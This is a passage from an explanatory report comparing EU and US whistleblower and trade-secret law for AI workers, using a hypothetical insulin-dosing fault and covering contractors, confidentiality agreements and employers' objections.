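Under Article 5 of Directive 2016/943, the EU's trade-secrets law, a judge must reject a trade-secret claim if the defendant revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. Misconduct can include more than breaches of law, and the article does not list permitted recipients. But an engineer learns whether this defence works only after the company has sued, and the defence does not stop the company from dismissing the engineer.

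The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 prohibits dismissal and other retaliation against people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, including product safety, public health and personal data. The AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of that Act. They must have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true. They can report through an internal channel, which companies with at least 50 workers must have, or directly to an authority. They may go public if the authority does not act in time, normally within three months, or if they have reason to believe that the public is in imminent danger. Someone who follows these rules does not violate a confidentiality agreement, provided they reasonably thought the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

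### California's SB 53 and the proposed federal act

SB 53, as published by FindLaw, forbids developers of the most powerful models from making contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting certain dangers, or punishing them for doing so. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that most safety staff probably qualify, but the boundary is unclear and courts may have to settle it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform their directors every quarter.

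The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill by Grassley and five others, would protect people who work on AI. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Secretary of Labor, and go to court if there was no decision within 180 days. A successful complainant would get their job back and receive twice their lost pay. No contract could waive these rights.

The bill is not yet law, and PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists it as still in committee. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In mid-October the National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for Congress to pass it. A House draft, the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence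 Act of 2026* (2026), has its own section on retaliation. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the House draft would also override state AI laws for three years, so its effect on California's whistleblower rules would depend on the final wording.

| Law | Status | Who has protection | What they may report | Whom they may tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
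| US trade-secret immunity | In force since 2016 | Any individual | Suspected violations of law | US officials, an attorney, a court under seal |
| Article 5, Directive 2016/943 | In force through national laws | Anyone facing a trade-secret claim | Misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity | No fixed list |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | In force through national laws | Workers, contractors, suppliers' staff and others | Breaches of EU law in listed areas | An internal channel, authorities, sometimes the public |
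| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Covered employees of frontier developers | Catastrophic risks, violations of SB 53's AI safety rules | California's attorney general, federal authorities, responsible people at the company |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI, unaddressed dangers, security weaknesses | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, responsible people at the company |

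### Phoning the other company

None of the American rules in the table protects A's engineer for phoning B. B is neither a government official nor the engineer's lawyer, and SB 53 and the proposed act cover internal reports only within the engineer's own company.

If the engineer only tells B to write out the units, A would have a weak trade-secret claim, because it is doubtful that the misreading itself is a trade secret. Prosecution is also unlikely, because the engineer is trying to protect patients. Trade-secret theft carries up to 10 years in prison, but GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* requires an intent to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner. A could still dismiss the engineer for breaking the employment contract.

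European law offers more ways to protect such a disclosure. Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive might defeat a trade-secret claim over the call if a court regarded A's silence as misconduct. The Whistleblower Directive also allows a company to open its internal reporting channel to people who work for its suppliers. If B did this, A's engineer could use the channel to report that B's product probably breaches EU safety rules, and A could not lawfully punish the engineer for it. Few customers may have thought of this, but B would only need to change its own reporting policy.

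An American engineer would have to tell an authority and hope that it warns B. LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. Even the right regulator can be slow. State Farm's researcher told NHTSA about Firestone's tyres in 1998, but the agency did not act for well over a year.

### Dangers that are lawful or too small

The dose fault may be neither illegal nor severe enough for some of these laws to apply. Under Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, a catastrophic risk in California must come from a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Misreading insulin doses is none of these. The deaths must also arise from a single incident, so 60 patients dying in 60 different hospitals would not qualify.

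California's older whistleblower law protects employees of any company who report violations of law to the government, including violations of SB 53. It has an exception for trade-secret information, so an engineer reporting a fault is safer describing it than attaching a test set to the report.

According to LawAI, New York protects reports of significant harm to even one person, and its law also covers contractors. A's engineer would therefore be better protected there than in California. In September, the state's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices, anonymously if they wish (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026).

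The proposed federal act would probably cover the fault too. It would protect people who report a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public health, and a tenfold insulin overdose fits that description. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to delete the words about the response. Under the current wording, A could point to a sentence in its manual about possible mistakes with medical text and argue that it had responded appropriately. The engineer would then have to defend a judgement about A's response as well as the danger.

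The act would not widen the trade-secret immunity, which would still require a suspected violation of law. If A's silence about the fault is dangerous but legal, the engineer should report the fault to the regulator without disclosing the test set.

In the EU, the engineer could argue that A is breaching Article 53 of the AI Act by leaving a known limitation out of the information it must give integrators. A report to the AI Office would then concern a breach of the Act, even if nobody could show that the fault was severe.

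An engineer at B has an easier case if B is ignoring the nurses' corrections. If the triage product is a medical device, US rules require its manufacturer to report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they recurred. The engineer could therefore suspect a specific violation and take B's logs and A's error rates to the FDA, and the federal immunity would cover both companies' secrets. SB 53's rules for covered employees would not help, because B does not develop frontier models.

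Legal protection for reporting an ethical concern depends largely on whether the conduct may also be unlawful. If A trained its model on patient records without a lawful basis, that may breach EU data-protection law, so the Whistleblower Directive would cover a report to the authorities. B's plan to sell triage scores to insurers might be legal if the hospital's contract allowed it. An engineer who considered the plan wrong but lawful would have little protection for telling anyone outside B. The same applies to disclosing a bias that harms some patients without breaking discrimination law.

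### Contractors and suppliers' staff

AI companies often use contractors to attack their models and test for dangers, LawAI notes, so contractors may be the first to see a hazard. SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover contractors, although early drafts did, according to the San Francisco Public Press article *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. A contractor who works full-time for one company might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, but they would find out whether the court agreed only after losing the work.

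The proposed federal act would cover independent contractors, but Gitau and colleagues note that it leaves out researchers employed by outside evaluation organisations, who have no contract of their own with the AI company. The act would not stop the company from retaliating against them, for instance by ending their access. Gitau and colleagues suggest covering anyone to whom a company gives access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. That wording would probably also cover B's engineers, since they receive A's error rates under the confidentiality agreement.

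The EU Whistleblower Directive covers people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. It also protects whistleblowers' relatives who could face retaliation in their own work. LawAI considers the lack of protection for relatives a strong deterrent to whistleblowing around San Francisco, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

The directive also protects the company the person works for, and it counts cancelling a contract for goods or services as retaliation. In the EU, A would therefore break the law if it cancelled B's contract because B's engineer had properly reported A to a regulator. None of the American laws clearly protects B like this. B's American managers may worry more about losing A's model than about a lawsuit, and pass that worry on to their staff.

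### Agreements that deter people before they speak

A confidentiality agreement can keep people silent even if no court would enforce it against them. Departing OpenAI employees risked losing their vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned, unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, at the risk of losing nearly $2 million. After the news site Vox reported the terms that May, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity, and it released most former employees from the promise.

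In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower law did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. In July, whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements discouraged reports to regulators. Grassley introduced his bill in May 2025. More than 20 public-interest groups soon urged Congress to pass it, partly because of confidentiality agreements, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*.

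These laws would solve only part of Kokotajlo's problem. SB 53 forbids agreements that stop covered employees from warning the attorney general about a catastrophic risk, but it does not forbid agreements that stop them from criticising the company in an interview. The proposed federal act does not protect public statements either.

Data workers have much less money and bargaining power than OpenAI's researchers. Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee (2025), in *How NDAs Became the AI Industry’s Tool for Surveillance and Silence*, report that the labour-rights organisation Equidem tried to interview people who label data and moderate content, mostly for outsourcing companies. In Colombia 75 of 105 workers declined, and in Kenya 68 of 110 did. Local organisers and union leaders blamed confidentiality agreements. One Kenyan labeller, subcontracted to work for Meta and OpenAI, said he could not even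 tell his family about the work.

The refusals are weaker evidence than the organisers' explanation suggests. Workers also decline interviews because they distrust strangers, are tired or fear losing their jobs for other reasons. Equidem had no comparison group of workers without confidentiality agreements, and both writers work with Equidem, which campaigns on these issues. But the accounts are consistent, and a worker who will not tell a therapist about the job is unlikely to tell a foreign customer that the labels are unreliable.

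US trade-secret immunity would do little for these workers, since it covers disclosures to American officials. A labeller in Nairobi would more naturally go to a Kenyan labour inspector. The EU directive covers subcontractors' staff, but only for breaches of EU law, and a European court would struggle to protect a job in Kenya. An AI company could do more by contractually requiring outsourcing firms to limit confidentiality agreements to customers' data and methods. Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee want the law to impose a similar limit.

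Some rules already prohibit deterring people from reporting. SEC Rule 21F-17, for example, makes it unlawful to impede people from contacting the SEC, even if nobody can show that a contract kept a particular person silent. Gitau and colleagues want the same rule for AI. The proposed act overrides an agreement once someone has reported, but most people who believe an agreement binds them will never report.

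### Employers' objections

Employers can object that reports will often be mistaken. An engineer sees only part of a system and may not know that another team has already fixed the fault, while an investigation takes time and damages the company's reputation. Luskin writes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that the bill requires good faith rather than proof of a violation. The bill's text is somewhat stricter, because it requires a reasonable belief that there was a violation, an unaddressed danger or a security weakness. An honest guess without any basis might not qualify. A test stricter than the bill's would also deter accurate reports, because engineers rarely have complete evidence before an investigation.

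Genuine secrets could also leak. If A's engineer gave the test set to an official and it reached D, A could not make it secret again. This is a good reason for the American immunity to require confidentiality. Federal officials who disclose trade secrets without authorisation commit a crime. The risk of leaks is also the best argument against protecting public disclosures. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosures only if other channels had failed or seemed futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious, and would exclude classified information. The engineer could warn the public about the dose fault without revealing anything about the training data.

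Employees who expect to lose their jobs may also file reports to protect themselves. Gitau and colleagues' proposal would make this more tempting, because it would treat any punishment within 90 days of a report as retaliation unless the employer proved otherwise. But employees have trouble proving an employer's motive. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objection to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Under SB 53, an employee has to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

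Employers would probably object most to a law that protected calls to customers, because B could use what it learned to negotiate a lower price. A narrower law would answer much of that objection. It could require the engineer to tell A's safety contact first and wait two working days, then allow the engineer to tell B's safety contact only what the fault is, when it occurs and what users can do. A and B could write the same protection into their supply contract now and give the engineer the right to enforce it.
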